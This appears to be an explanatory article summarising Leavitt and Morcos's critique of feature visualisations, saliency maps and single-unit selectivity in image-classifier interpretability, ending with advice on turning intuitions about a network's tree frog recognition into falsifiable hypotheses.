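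They begin with an example of how intuition fails in high dimensions. In the familiar bell curve, values near the middle are the most common. In many dimensions, nearly all of a bell curve's mass lies in a thin shell some distance from the centre, although one might expect most of it to be near the centre. For random noise made of 150,528 numbers, as many as in the frog photograph, each with a standard deviation of 1, the distance from the centre is almost always close to 388. An image at the exact centre would be plain grey, unlike the static that the distribution produces.

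A feature visualisation can be misleading. Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár, in which a unit responds to images of random noise. A search for the image that activates the unit most might produce a grey square, even though the images it normally responds to look like static. Someone who saw only the grey square would misunderstand what the unit does.

Saliency maps are appealing for a different reason. Gradients emphasise edges, which people find striking, so a map made from gradients tends to look sensible even if it has little to do with the network. Leavitt and Morcos say that such methods gave researchers the answer they wanted, whether or not it was true. Many people would expect a network to rely on a frog's face, so a map that highlights the face is especially easy to accept.

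Leavitt and Morcos make a similar criticism of research on single units. It's easier to think about one unit that responds to cats than about a pattern across hundreds of units, but that unit may not be important. In earlier research, Morcos and colleagues found that networks whose units responded more selectively to particular classes were no better at classifying new images, and sometimes worse. Removing a unit from a trained network is a limited test, because the rest of the network developed with that unit present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty that discouraged selectivity for classes. The networks could largely do without selectivity, and reducing it sometimes improved their performance.

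This result weakens the inference that a network with a tree frog unit needs that unit to recognise tree frogs. It is less informative about features that many classes share, such as eyes. A network could depend heavily on an eye detector even if it had no unit that responds only to tree frogs.

Leavitt and Morcos consider intuition an essential starting point for research. They recommend turning it into a claim that an experiment could prove wrong, measuring the result, and checking with human participants whether an explanation informs them. They also say that the more strongly someone feels that a picture makes sense, the more sceptical that person should be. Some of the studies they recommend as models, including the randomisation tests and Alqaraawi and colleagues' user study, test intuitions well.

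Researchers can improve a vague hypothesis about how the network recognises tree frogs in stages. "The network has an intuition for frogs' eyes" is too vague to test, because it's unclear what result would count against it. "The network contains units that respond to eyes" is testable but weak, since those units might not affect the label. A better hypothesis is that setting the eye units to zero will make the network label fewer tree frogs correctly. The strongest version also predicts that accuracy will fall more when researchers remove the units that respond most selectively to eyes, and that it will fall mainly on photographs where the eyes are visible. If the network represents eyes by a combination of units, removing that combination should reduce accuracy more than removing any one of them.
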